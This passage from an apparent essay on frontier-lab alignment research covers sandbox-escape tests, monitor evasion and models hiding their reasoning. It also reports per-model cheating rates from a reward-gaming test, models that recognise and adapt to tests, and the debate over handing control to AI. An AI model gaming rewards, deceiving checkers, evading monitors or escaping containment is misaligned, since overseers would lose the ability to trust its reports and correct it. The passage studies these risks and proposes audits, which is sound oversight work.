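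Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November that this last ability closely follows improvements in pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining has sped up sharply this year, which makes its models better researchers but also weakens its best means of checking their research.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported the same trend in December in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor". Models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning reveals when told to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models got past the monitor more often than older ones. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show whether they would choose to do this. The institute doesn't think any other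 monitoring method can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity can make up some of the loss. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news tracker.

There is also evidence that the step-by-step approach works. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often models cheat to get a good score in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time. Developers can evidently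 reduce a fault once they can measure it. But a model could also cheat less because it recognizes the test, and developers have only just begun to measure covert poor work.

Other researchers have found AI less useful for alignment than the labs hope. Arcadia Impact, a safety organisation, built a system to automate some of its own alignment research. It didn't speed up the researchers, but it did help show how such systems fail, according to the team's post in LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026). A small group can't match the tools inside a frontier lab, so this result is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic could manage.

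### Models that staff don't want to release

In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the two main worries are that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get around safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them. Some staff think these problems can be solved, while others want training to stop. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

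The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models. But the report fits what the companies have published, and neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even to its own disadvantage.

Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered, correctly, that this wouldn't make a model safe. Automated alignment research requires a lab to give its strongest models access to its own code and experiments, usually before anyone outside has tested those models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had finished its outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. Requiring a model to pass a test before release doesn't limit what the model does inside the lab before then.

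### Who would decide

The labs could solve all of this and still face Mowshowitz's question of who makes the decisions afterwards. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes how people could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's site, he imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If that happens across the economy, competition pushes people out of the important decisions. Ball opposes this outcome but thinks many people in the industry quietly expect it.

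*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a big lab who said that handing control to AI wasn't their preferred outcome but that they could see no other. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when *Handing over humanity* came out, so the estimate is closer to an impression than a survey.

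The argument became public in late November, when Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reported that some employees associated with Dario Amodei believed people would and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. Axios also mentioned an old product slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly rejected handing control of society to AI. Anthropic's rivals had a motive to object, since they privately worried that such talk would increase political opposition to the whole industry.

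Amodei called the accusation absurd in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished rule by AI from AI designing a drug or writing software by itself, which he often welcomes. He also wrote that AI alignment research needs caution "because we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system". So he concedes that the third premise, which the lab he heads is relying on, is uncertain.

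Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams doesn't believe it, and argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would have started by asking the public whether to build such systems.

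Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, has also disavowed Ball's "silent consensus". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control. As Mowshowitz describes it, Barak's plan is for developers to use AI to monitor AI and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that no misaligned system could endanger the world. Barak says the present path won't achieve this and that people would quickly lose control. The plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

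Barak's proposal is more concrete than most, but it covers only how people would stay in control, not how they would use that control. The denials that lab leaders want AI to govern are also incomplete, because in Ball's account AI could come to govern without anyone wanting it to. Amodei says his preferred safeguard, oversight by a group of democratic governments, would be "the work of years", but his co-founder Jack Clark thinks an AI model will probably train its successor by the end of 2028.

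### When a series of tests is a plan

A lab can reasonably reply that nobody could write a detailed plan for systems that don't exist yet. Drug companies don't know at the start of a trial whether the drug works or what harm it may do. They give it to a few people, then to more, and stop if too many fall ill. This is a good plan even though it doesn't predict the result. By the same reasoning, a lab is acting sensibly if it tests each model, fixes the problems it finds, and stops when it can't fix them.

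OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that it had paused training of some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. It has also built a system called Control Room that lets staff watch the computing jobs its models run and shut them down quickly.

The sponsors of a drug trial write its rules before they see the results, and large trials often have an independent committee that reviews the data. The Future of Life Institute points out that the labs, by contrast, have called for a pause without saying what would trigger one, what would end it or who would judge. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal safety group, although a board committee can reverse that decision. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

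For the weak premise, a lab could publish a rule in advance. It could plant faults in AI-written alignment research, including deliberately poor work of the kind Astra produced, and count how many its monitors and reviewers miss. If they caught 59 in a row, the lab could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. A lab that failed this test would not use that model for alignment research until it passed on a new set of faults. Passing wouldn't prove the model trustworthy, because the planted faults may be easier to find than those a smarter model would make, but a failure would still be a clear reason to stop, and an outsider could check whether the lab had stopped.

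Outside checks are becoming more realistic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and that three bills in Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated.

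Such reports could also show whether people are handing over control, whatever the company's policy is. A lab could list the decisions that its staff must make themselves, such as what to train next and whether a model is safe to use, and publish how often they reject the AI's recommendation. If staff almost never reject it, an auditor could check whether they understood what they approved in a sample of those decisions.
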